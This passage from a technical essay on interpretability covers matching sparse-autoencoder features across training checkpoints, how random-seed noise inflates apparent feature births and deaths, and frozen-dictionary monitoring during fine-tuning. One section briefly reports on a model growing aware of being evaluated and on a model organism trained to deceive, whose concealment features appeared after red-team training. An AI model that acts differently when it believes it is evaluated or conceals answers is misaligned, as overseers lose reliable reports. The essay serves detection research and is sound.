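Stecher and colleagues avoid this by excluding any feature active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, or 100 tokens in their sample. That makes the scores much steadier, but it could easily exclude a feature connected with a rare harmful behaviour. A larger sample helps, since a feature active once in 100,000 tokens would be active on about 30 tokens in a sample of 3 million. The team could also add text likely to bring out the behaviours it is worried about, but a correlation measured on that mixture wouldn't be comparable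 with one measured on ordinary text.

### Turning scores into matches

Nearest-neighbour matching gives each old feature the new feature with which it scores highest, so two old features can end up with the same partner. Greedy matching doesn't allow this. It takes the highest score in the whole table, sets those two features aside and repeats. The Hungarian algorithm also pairs features one-to-one, but it looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total:

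$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i s\big(i, \pi(i)\big)$$

where $s$ is whichever score the team has chosen. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give a simple reason for using it. If one SAE is just a reshuffled copy of another, the best pairing undoes the shuffle and shows that their features are the same.

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose three old features, A1 to A3, have these correlations with three new ones, B1 to B3:

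| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Greedy matching pairs A1 with B1 first because their score of 0.90 is the highest. This leaves A2 without its only good match. Greedy matching then pairs A3 with B3 and A2 with B2, for a total score of 1.60. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.05.

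Suppose the team accepts only matches of at least 0.5. Greedy matching keeps one match and reports two births, B2 and B3. The Hungarian algorithm keeps two matches and reports one birth, B3. The model and the dictionaries are the same in both cases, so the extra birth comes from the matching algorithm.

Nearest-neighbour matching would also report only B3 as new, since B2 has a score of 0.80 with A1. But matching old features to new ones would pair both A1 and A2 with B1, and matching new features to old ones would pair both B1 and B2 with A1. These overlapping matches are untidy but could be informative, because they may mean that A1 and A2 have partly merged or that A1 has split.

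The Hungarian algorithm's matching can have a higher total score and still be wrong. If B1 is the later form of A1, the algorithm has given both A1 and A2 the wrong partner. It can also lose good matches when a threshold is applied afterwards. Suppose A1 scores 0.60 with B1 and 0.45 with B2, while A2 scores 0.45 with B1 and 0 with B2. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the two pairs at 0.45, which total 0.90, and a threshold of 0.5 then rejects them both. Greedy matching would have kept A1–B1. Setting every score below the threshold to zero before running the Hungarian algorithm prevents this loss.

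On real dictionaries, the algorithms' results may differ much less than this. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbour matching with the Hungarian algorithm, both methods matched 97.8% of the features that either one matched. They prefer nearest-neighbour matching because it needs far less computation. But their comparison used cosines between SAEs trained from different random starts, and I would expect larger differences when scores are lower and several features have the same best match. Even a 2% difference could be a few hundred features in a dictionary of 16,384, and a team may be looking for only a handful of new ones.

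### Where to set the threshold

A one-to-one algorithm pairs every feature if the dictionaries are the same size, however poor the fit, so a similarity threshold is needed to decide which pairs count as matches. The usual threshold for cosine similarity is 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it with nearest-neighbour matching, and counts a feature as stable only if its match reaches 0.7 in every other dictionary tested. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter measure, which matches encoder and decoder directions separately and requires both matchings to give the same partner with similarities above 0.7. That paper ignores the sign of the cosine, which seems unwise for comparing checkpoints because SAE feature activations are normally only positive, so two features with opposite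 directions push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

Having a clear partner is very different from passing the threshold. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data from the same Gemma-2-2B model and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. These are the results for one type of SAE, called BatchTopK:

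| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Both cosines also reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

A team using the stricter rule would have declared at least 71% of the features unmatched, even though the language model never changed. In the SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the decoder cosine between matched features averaged 0.45. This is far below 0.7 but also far above the chance level of about 0.1, so most of the matched features were probably related in some way.

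Lowering the threshold would recover some of these matches but also add incorrect ones. Ghosh and colleagues describe one pair with an alignment between 0.4 and 0.6 in which the first feature responds to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both features respond to comparative adjectives. These are single examples, and automatic descriptions of features can be wrong, but they suggest that a middling cosine is not enough to show that two features are the same. A fixed threshold of 0.7 also provides no estimate of how many matches are wrong, unlike the cut-off in CellReg.

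The amount of data used to train the SAEs therefore affects the number of apparent births. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations only slightly worse than the reference, so a team trying to save money could easily think it was good enough. At a minimum, every checkpoint's SAE should be trained on the same number of tokens. More data may not solve the problem completely. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries will converge if, among other conditions, there is only one best dictionary apart from the order of its features, and training finds it, but it is doubtful whether real activations have one.

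### Parameter folding

Cosine similarity ignores how strong a feature must be before it becomes active. Balagansky and colleagues account for this threshold in SAE Match, a method they built to match features across the layers of a finished Gemma 2 model. Using it to match features across checkpoints is therefore an extrapolation.

The Gemma SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature $j$ its own threshold $\theta_j$ and sets any value below that threshold to zero. Parameter folding moves these thresholds into the weights:

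$$W'_{\mathrm{enc}} = \mathrm{diag}(1/\theta)\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad b'_{\mathrm{enc}} = b_{\mathrm{enc}}/\theta, \qquad W'_{\mathrm{dec}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\theta), \qquad \theta' = 1$$

Folding divides the encoder's output for feature $j$ by $\theta_j$ and multiplies its decoder vector by $\theta_j$, so the SAE's output is unchanged. But the length of the decoder vector is now proportional to the feature's threshold. If two features point the same way but have thresholds of 2 and 10, their cosine similarity is 1, while the squared distance between their folded decoder vectors is 64.

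SAE Match looks for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared distance. If the original decoder directions have length 1, the total for the decoder is

$$\sum_i \big\lVert \theta_i d_i - \theta'_{\pi(i)} d'_{\pi(i)} \big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \theta_i^2 + \sum_j \theta_j'^2 - 2\sum_i \theta_i\,\theta'_{\pi(i)} \cos\!\big(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

where $\theta'_j$ is now the original threshold of feature $j$ in the second dictionary. The first two sums are the same for every pairing, so the method maximises a sum of cosines weighted by the thresholds. Features with high thresholds get priority and tend to end up with each other. Balagansky and colleagues explain the benefit of folding by the growth of activations from layer to layer. For the decoder, though, uniform growth would multiply every weighted cosine by the same factor and leave the best pairing as it was. Any improvement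 there must come from differences between individual features.

Folding does seem to improve the matches. A language model compared written descriptions of the matched features and judged them similar more often with folding than without. It judged almost no matches to have the same meaning in the earliest layers, and more after the tenth. Balagansky and colleagues also tried chaining matches, from layer A to B and then from B to C, instead of matching A to C directly. This worked over short distances, but the chained matches became worse than direct ones as the distance grew. A team that only matches neighbouring checkpoints could accumulate errors in the same way, and could check for this by occasionally matching a checkpoint directly to a much older one.

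Squared distances also make it harder to keep one cut-off for a whole run, because they depend on the size of the activations. Stecher and colleagues found that the average length of an activation in one layer of Pythia-160M fell from 33.4 at step 40,000 to 13.6 at the end of training. A cut-off that suited step 40,000 would be far too lenient at the end. TopK SAEs have no thresholds to fold, but a feature's average value when active might serve instead.

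### Two studies from 2024

In *Sparse Features Through Time*, Inglis (2024) trained separate SAEs on checkpoints of Pythia-70M, partly in the hope of eventually detecting deceptive capabilities as they form. The work was a four-week project for an AI alignment course and won the course's interpretability prize. Inglis concluded that features could be matched across checkpoints, and that simpler features appeared early in training and more complex ones later. This was encouraging for such a small model, but it is harder to show how many of the matches are wrong than to show that matches exist.

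The other study is Horn and Elliott's *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024). They trained a one-layer transformer on English and Python code, fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple children's stories, then merged the two by interpolating between their weights. They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 features on each of the four models and correlated the features' activation profiles over 3 million tokens. They called a feature persisting if its correlation with a feature in the later model was above 0.8. A feature of the earlier model without such a match was disappearing, and a feature of the later model without one was emerging. They chose the 0.8 threshold after several rounds of inspecting pairs by hand.

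Only 959 of the original features, about 6%, persisted into either fine-tuned model. Horn and Elliott could trace 1,210 of the merged model's features to one of its parents. Of these, 481 went back to the original model and 729 had emerged during fine-tuning. Of the features that persisted from the original through the Lua model to the merged one, 20% tracked punctuation.

Some of the 94% of features that went missing after fine-tuning would probably have gone missing even if Horn and Elliott had trained a second SAE on the unchanged model. They also trained each SAE on a different mixture of text, chosen to reflect its model's training data, which is another reason for the dictionaries to differ. The missing features therefore don't show that fine-tuning destroyed 94% of what the model had represented.

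Horn and Elliott's two detailed cases show how much their classification depends on the threshold. A feature for assigning a value to a variable appeared in all four models, with an average correlation of 85.1%, not far above the 80% cut-off. A feature for Python's exception handling had a best correlation of only 40.8% in the Lua model, so they classed it as disappearing, which makes sense because Lua has no equivalent of Python's "except" clause. But the closest Lua feature still responded to exceptions to some extent, and was seven times more active on other tokens. The original feature may have vanished or broadened into something else, and a correlation below 80% is compatible with both.

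## Measuring how many mismatches are noise

Horn and Elliott did not measure how many of their missing features were seed noise. A team can measure this by training two SAEs on the same checkpoint, with the same settings and text, changing only the random seed, which sets their starting weights. The team then matches the two dictionaries as it would match dictionaries from different checkpoints. Because the language model is identical, any feature without a match is seed noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss for every SAE.

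### How often a feature reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control on an unusually large scale, training 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights.

They then took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. A feature counted as present in another SAE if any decoder direction there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. The estimated reappearance probability of feature $i$ is the share of the other SAEs that contain it:

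$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}, \qquad N = 95$$

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Some 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The shape of the histogram fits Gerasimov and colleagues' description of relatively few features lying in the middle, but 38% still fall between the two limits. These must reappear about 60% of the time on average to give the overall average of 75%.

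Ignoring unstable features would leave most of the noise in place. Between two seeds, about 4,100 of the 16,384 features have no match. Only about 1,600 features are unstable, and the stable ones can contribute at most about 430 mismatches, so roughly half of the mismatches or more come from the middle group, the features that some SAEs find and others don't.

Unstable features are active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tend to respond to spelling. A typical unstable feature is described as responding to the letters "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word, and a typical stable one to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "so as to". The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy.

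To test how much unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Deleting stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, which suggests that most of the noise matters little. But the test averages over ordinary web text, where deleting a feature for a rare harmful behaviour would also hardly affect the predictions, so instability alone isn't a good reason to dismiss a particular new feature.

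### When the features change but the space does not

Unstable features can still reflect real structure in a model's activations. Suppose a model uses a three-dimensional part of its activation space, and one SAE describes it with three perpendicular directions. Another SAE could choose three different perpendicular directions, none of which has a cosine above 0.67 with any of the first three. Both SAEs have found the same space, but none of their features match at a threshold of 0.7.

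Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrestricted directions and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost every time, but directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupy a smaller space than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was 59–65% of the 768 available, against about 80% for stable features. The main subspace of one SAE's unstable features also approximated that of another's well. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because even a random subspace of about 450 dimensions (59% of 768) would capture 59% of a direction's squared length on average. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism may not explain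 every unstable feature.

### Why noise rates differ so much

Paulo and Belrose found far more noise in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Their matching rule is stricter than that of Gerasimov and colleagues because it tests the encoder directions as well as the decoder directions. They also used different models and larger dictionaries, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole gap between 42% and 75%.

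Paulo and Belrose then compared nine SAEs. About 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs and levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would have no counterpart however many SAEs were compared.

Many of these unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted with 86.5% accuracy where it was active, yet its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10. If this feature had appeared at a new checkpoint, a researcher reading its description could easily have concluded that the model had just learned something about legal citations.

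Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They measure the agreement between dictionaries with a single score, PW-MCC, which is the average cosine under the best one-to-one matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos\big(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\big)\big|$$

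where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the decoder directions of the two dictionaries. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This is an average similarity, so it does not mean that 80% of the features matched. A score of 0.80 could come from every pair having a cosine of 0.80, or from four-fifths of the pairs being identical and the rest unrelated. In the comparison that Song and colleagues break down, about 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which is roughly in line with Gerasimov and colleagues' 75% at the higher threshold of 0.7. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest score, so 0.80 is probably better than a team would get without tuning for it.

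The score hides a large difference between common and rare features:

| Active tokens per million | Features | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A feature connected with a rare behaviour would probably be near the top of this table, where the noise rate is highest. A team should therefore judge rare features that seem new against the noise rate for rare features, because the average rate for the whole dictionary would make them look more significant than they are.

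SAEs trained from different seeds can show low agreement even when each has recovered the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data that had only 80 true features. The SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but their agreement with one another was only 0.77. Because they had twice as many features as the data, each SAE could represent the same true features in a slightly different way.

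The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is most stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that older SAEs, which use ReLU and a penalty on the size of the code, had almost no unstable features and about 80% stable ones, although they reconstructed activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable than TopK. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable than ReLU, possibly in part because their ReLU SAEs contained many rarely active features, which lowered their average stability, but this doesn't fully settle the disagreement.

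The noise rate also depends on the model and the layer, so a published rate is a poor substitute for measuring one's own. In Gerasimov and colleagues' other experiments, the share of unstable features ranged from 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where the SAE had 65,536 features. Training the GPT-2 SAEs for longer lowered the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a much smaller dictionary, of 15 features, from five seeds and matched 14 of the 15 (93.3%).

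### Subtracting the noise

Suppose a team's dictionaries each have 16,384 features and the same 25% noise rate as those of Gerasimov and colleagues. Then about 4,100 features (0.25 × 16,384) will seem to disappear between two checkpoints even with no training in between, and about as many will seem to be new. If the team finds that 30% of features, or about 4,900, are unmatched between two real checkpoints, only the extra 5 percentage points, about 820 features, are evidence of change in the model.

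This subtraction assumes that training and seed noise remove different features, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Let $n$ be the noise rate, $u$ the unmatched share between checkpoints, and $t$ the share of features that training changed enough to lose their match. If the two causes are independent, a feature keeps its match only if it escapes both, so

$$1 - u = (1-n)(1-t), \qquad t = 1 - \frac{0.70}{0.75} \approx 6.7\%$$

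which is about 1,090 features. If training mostly changes features that would have gone unmatched anyway, $t$ could be as high as 30%. So 5% is the lowest value consistent with the figures, and the true value could be well above it if training mainly affects rare features, since these are also the noisiest.

The subtraction also requires the noise rate to be the same in the control as in the real comparison. Both must use the same dictionary size, matching rule, threshold and amount of SAE training data. The amount of training data had a large effect on the match rates that Ghosh and colleagues measured. A team should measure the noise at both checkpoints, because the later model may be easier or harder for an SAE to describe. The team also needs to correct for any rotation of the activation space between checkpoints. The control doesn't include the effect of this rotation, because both of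 its SAEs are trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds.

Matching by activation profile needs a separate noise measurement, because features whose decoder directions agree can have different activation profiles. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that two SAEs with the same dictionary can give very different feature activations for the same data.

The noise rate will vary from one pair of seeds to another. If each feature found or lost its match independently, the number of mismatches would have a standard deviation of at most about 55 features, or 0.3 percentage points. The real variation is probably larger, because several matches fail together when one SAE divides up a group of features differently. Training a few more SAEs would show how much larger. Song and colleagues found that two or three were enough for a stable average score. *Reconstruction Converges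 Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* points out that comparisons between seeds are not independent measurements. Five SAEs make ten pairs, for example, but each SAE appears in four of them, so a team that treats the pairs as ten separate experiments will be overconfident.

### A mixture model for features

Subtraction estimates how many features changed, but it doesn't give a probability for any particular match. CellReg calculates these probabilities for neurons from its "same" and "different" curves. A team could calibrate similar curves for features using pairs of seeds. None of these studies of seed noise does this, so it is only a proposal.

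Paulo and Belrose's results give some reason to think a mixture like CellReg's could work here. The cosines of their matched pairs have two peaks, a high one for "hits", which usually respond to similar text, and a low one for "misses", which are usually unrelated. A team would first fit the mixture to the scores between two seeds from one checkpoint, with $w_0$ as the share of hits. It would then keep the two curves fixed and fit only a new share, $w_1$, to the scores between two checkpoints. The drop from $w_0$ to $w_1$ estimates the loss of hits due to training. As in CellReg, the mixture also gives each pair a probability of being a hit.

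A version with a single cut-off shows the idea. Suppose that the seed pairs are 80% hits, and that 90% of hits and 5% of misses reach a cosine of 0.7. Then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%, of all seed pairs reach 0.7. If only 69% do so between checkpoints, then

$$w_1 = \frac{0.69 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} \approx 0.75$$

so the share of hits has fallen by about 5 points, a little more than the 4-point fall in the raw count.

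The curve for misses could be estimated partly from pairs known to be wrong. Random directions provide a lower limit, and *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a formula for their best cosines that is accurate to within 0.03%. But real features cluster more than random directions do, so a better source might be each feature's nearest neighbour *within its own dictionary*, which is a different feature unless the SAE has learned a duplicate. UnitMatch uses neighbouring neurons from the same session in much the same way.

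Two problems could spoil the fit. First, the humps may overlap too much, as they seem to in Song and colleagues' seed comparison. Pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58 are only about 16% less dense, per unit of cosine, than pairs between 0.20 and 0.34, so only a shallow dip separates the humps. An automatic judge rated the similarity of the pairs' descriptions at an average of 4.1 out of 10 in the dip and 8.3 above it, and many pairs in the dip may be partly the same. Second, a feature that survives training may have drifted, turning slightly and so scoring lower. A hit curve calibrated on an unchanged model would count some of these features as misses, so calibration should work best for checkpoints that are close together.

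### Reducing the noise

With more seeds, a team can demand stronger evidence before it calls a feature dead. Suppose it trains five SAEs on each checkpoint and counts a feature as dead only if all five at the old checkpoint contain it and none of the five at the new one do. For a feature in one of the old SAEs that training has not changed, with reappearance probability $p$, the chance of a false death is

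$$p^4(1-p)^5$$

which is highest at $p = 4/9$, where it is about 0.2%. Even if every one of 16,384 features had that worst value, the rule would produce only about 34 false deaths, compared with about 4,100 from a single pair of SAEs. The same rule works in reverse for births.

The rule requires ten SAEs instead of two, and it misses many changes. If a feature that reappears 60% of the time really vanishes from the model, the chance that all four of the other old SAEs contained it is only $0.6^4$, or 13%, so the rule is best at detecting changes in stable features.

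Gerasimov and colleagues built a better dictionary by pooling features from SAEs trained with different seeds. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and trained the result briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features and reconstructed activations almost as well as the original. On four other benchmarks, it did slightly better in two and slightly worse in two. Some of its features moved back towards less reproducible directions during the brief training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. The method needed only a modest number of source SAEs. Pooling has a serious drawback for monitoring, though, because a newly formed feature may still be so weak that few seeds find it, and the pool would then leave it out.

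Another option is to match subspaces. If $X$ holds the decoder directions of a group of features at the new checkpoint, and $P$ projects onto the main $r$ dimensions of the corresponding group at the old one, then the share of the new group that lies in the old space is

$$\frac{\lVert P X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

Gerasimov and colleagues used this measure between seeds. A team could also compute it between checkpoints and compare the result with the value for two seeds and with $r/d$, the value expected for a random subspace. If the result fell below the seed value, the group would have moved into new dimensions, not merely been represented by an SAE that learned different directions within the old ones. But one new feature would hardly change the measure for a group that spans hundreds of dimensions, so subspace matching works best for small groups of related features.

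Some methods are meant to make the SAEs themselves more consistent. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports significantly better agreement across seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. It also attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, which tie their features to examples from the data, to the use of the same starting weights in every run. Shared starting weights may have inflated other results too. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma SAEs used by Balagansky and colleagues started from the same seed, and they think the success of SAE Match across layers probably depended on this.

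As a noise control, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a model that handles images and text, with a different seed and data order. The average cosine between features with the same index was 0.93, and only 0.44% of features had their best match at another index. Independent starting weights would have scrambled the indices, so the two runs almost certainly shared them. Their agreement shows that data order matters little, but it doesn't measure the noise between SAEs that start from different weights.

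### Controls on randomly initialised models

A dictionary can also look convincing when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made part of the SAE random, for example by fixing random decoder directions. Such SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. If a team used the same fixed decoder for every checkpoint's SAE, each feature's decoder direction would have a cosine of 1 with its earlier self, so the model would seem unchanged.

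An SAE can reconstruct its data well without recovering the true features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data made from 256 known features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered all the features, and the learned direction closest to a typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it. The SAEs used the older ReLU design, so TopK SAEs might do better.

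Agreement between seeds distinguishes trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply and most features were unstable, although many still had high interpretability scores. A team that follows pre-training can run this check on the checkpoint from step 0. The result also implies that the noise rate is probably very high early in pre-training and falls as the model learns. If the team measured noise only on the finished model and subtracted that rate throughout the run, it would mistake much of the early noise for births and deaths.

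## Freezing, pooling or updating a single dictionary

A team needs to match features between checkpoints, and control for noise in the matching, only if it trains an unrelated dictionary at each one. It can instead give each feature the same number for the whole run, in one of three ways. The one that takes the least compute is to train a single SAE on the starting model and run every later checkpoint's activations through it. The team could also train one SAE on pooled activations from all the checkpoints, or train a new SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the previous one's weights. With all three methods, a feature's meaning can still change while its number stays the same, and a new feature can be missed.

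### Reading every checkpoint through the starting model's dictionary

Once the first dictionary exists, each new checkpoint needs only one pass over the sample text, so freezing works well while training is still running. Wang and colleagues used this method on GPT-4o. They trained their SAE on the base model with 136 billion tokens of pre-training text, then applied it to chat conversations with the fine-tuned versions. Repeating that training for every checkpoint would take an enormous amount of compute. Their "toxic persona" feature was in the base-model dictionary, so something like it probably existed before the harmful fine-tuning made it more active. A frozen dictionary is best suited to detecting such changes in existing features.

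Anthropic made a similar observation about Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, during post-training the model became more aware of being evaluated, and SAE features related to evaluations became active more often. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend started with 43 features that distinguish concealing answers from confessing ones in a model that Anthropic had trained to deceive. Hoffend then looked for these features at earlier stages of training and found that the ones associated with deflecting questions appeared only after adversarial red-team training. This method dates a change after the fact, because nobody would have known during the run which 43 features to watch.

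The reading itself is simple. For a feature $f$ that is active at both checkpoints, with encoder direction $w_f$, the encoder's offsets cancel and the change in its value on a token is

$$z_f^{(t)} - z_f^{(0)} = w_f \cdot \big(x^{(t)} - x^{(0)}\big)$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the activation at checkpoint $t$. So the frozen SAE measures how far the activation has moved along a fixed direction. If the model represents French legal prose as strongly as before, but its direction has turned by 45 degrees away from $w_f$, the reading falls to about 71% of its old value. A weaker representation in the old direction would give the same reading.

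### Whether the dictionary still fits

The method depends on the starting dictionary still describing the later model. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane et al., 2024) found that it usually does after chat training. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about as much as using reconstructions from an SAE trained on the chat model. The base SAEs failed on tokens with unusually long activation vectors (fewer than 1% of tokens) and on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual.

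Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, repeated the test on models with more specialised training. Their Gemma model had been fine-tuned first for chat and then on Python code.

| | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on maths | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between old and new activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
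| Variance explained on the old model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Variance explained on the new model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Average correlation between a feature's old and new activation profiles | 0.958 | 0.39 |

The Mistral dictionary remained usable, while the Gemma dictionary was far worse than always predicting the average activation. About 10% of the Gemma features still had correlations above 0.8, though Kutsyk and colleagues say this could be noise. They ran both tests on the SAEs' original training text, not on maths or Python, the subjects of the fine-tuning, so the dictionaries may fit worse there.

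The Gemma result also shows how a bad fit can produce false births. On the base model, 48.1% of the dictionary's 16,384 features were never active in the sample, but on the fine-tuned model only 0.1% were. Counting every newly active feature as a birth would have given nearly 7,900 births. In a sample of 100 of these features, no activation exceeded 1.1, and Kutsyk and colleagues think the silent directions were only slightly off. A team should check the variance explained at every checkpoint before reading individual features, and should require more than a faint activation before counting a birth.

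A frozen dictionary is less suitable for pre-training. McCann's Pythia-70M dictionary failed completely on a distant checkpoint from the same run. A dictionary from the end of training might be more useful, but it can't be trained until the run is over.

### Fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B

In May 2026, Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used frozen dictionaries to follow fine-tuning as it happened. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and paused the three longer runs every 400 training examples. At each pause, Chopra passed the same held-out examples through the model and a public SAE for the original model, then computed two cosines for each token. One compared the activation with its value before fine-tuning. The other did the same for the full list of feature values. These are the results at layer 22 of 26, using a dictionary of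 262,144 features:

| Fine-tuning task | Activations after 2,000 examples | Features after 400 examples | Features after 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| School maths problems | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.762 | 0.707 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations mask significant changes in meaning. Some of the gap may be arithmetic, however. Activations at one layer often have a large component in common, which keeps their cosines high, and the SAE subtracts an offset before it computes its features. Suppose that nine-tenths of an activation's squared length is a common component that fine-tuning leaves alone. An overall cosine of 0.96 then implies a cosine in the remaining tenth of

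$$\frac{0.96 - 0.90}{0.10} = 0.6$$

which is close to the lowest feature cosine in the table. The SAE's thresholds can widen the gap further. A feature just above its threshold drops to zero after a tiny change, and a dictionary with 262,144 entries probably has many near-duplicates that can replace one another. A useful control would be to add random noise to the original activations until their cosine also falls to 0.96, then see how far the feature cosine falls. Chopra doesn't report one.

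The timing of the falls in feature cosine is a bigger problem for monitoring. More than half of each fall came within the first 400 examples, and on the fourth task, formatting calls to software tools, 50 examples were enough to lower the cosine to 0.873. An alarm based on feature cosine would therefore sound early in almost any fine-tuning run, including harmless ones, so the team would need to look at particular features.

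Chopra also tried a method that finds the main directions in which the activations moved, nudges the original activations along each one, and records which features switch on or off. Training the model to refuse harmful requests disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and was the only task to disrupt more features at the earlier layer than at the later one. Chopra takes this as a sign that safety training works differently from other fine-tuning. But the method lists the top ten features for each direction it flags as unusual, so these counts represent three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the feature cosines, safety training followed the same pattern as the other tasks, changing layer 7 (0.898) much less than layer 22 (0.707).

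### Does reconstruction error reveal a new feature?

A frozen dictionary has no entry for a feature that forms later. The new feature still affects the old entries' readings, because their thousands of encoder directions cover the whole activation space, but the effect may be faint and spread over many unrelated entries. Suppose a new feature adds a vector of length 10, and its highest cosine similarity with any old entry is 0.07, which arises by chance. The closest entry's reading then changes by only about 0.7, and the SAE's sparsity rule may remove even that.

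Most of the new vector should therefore end up in the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. It would hardly change the average error, though. Suppose that the feature is active on one token in 10,000 and contributes 10% of the usual variance there. It can raise the unexplained share of variance by at most

$$0.0001 \times 0.10 = 0.00001$$

or a thousandth of a percentage point. The Mistral model's maths training raised it by 10 percentage points, ten thousand times as much. Even on the tokens where the new feature is active, it would add only about as much error as the general loss of fit, so a list of the worst-reconstructed tokens might not expose it either.

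The direction of the errors is more promising than their size, because a new feature pushes the error the same way each time it is active. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, developed a method that could exploit this. They froze an existing SAE and trained a second, much smaller one on its reconstruction errors:

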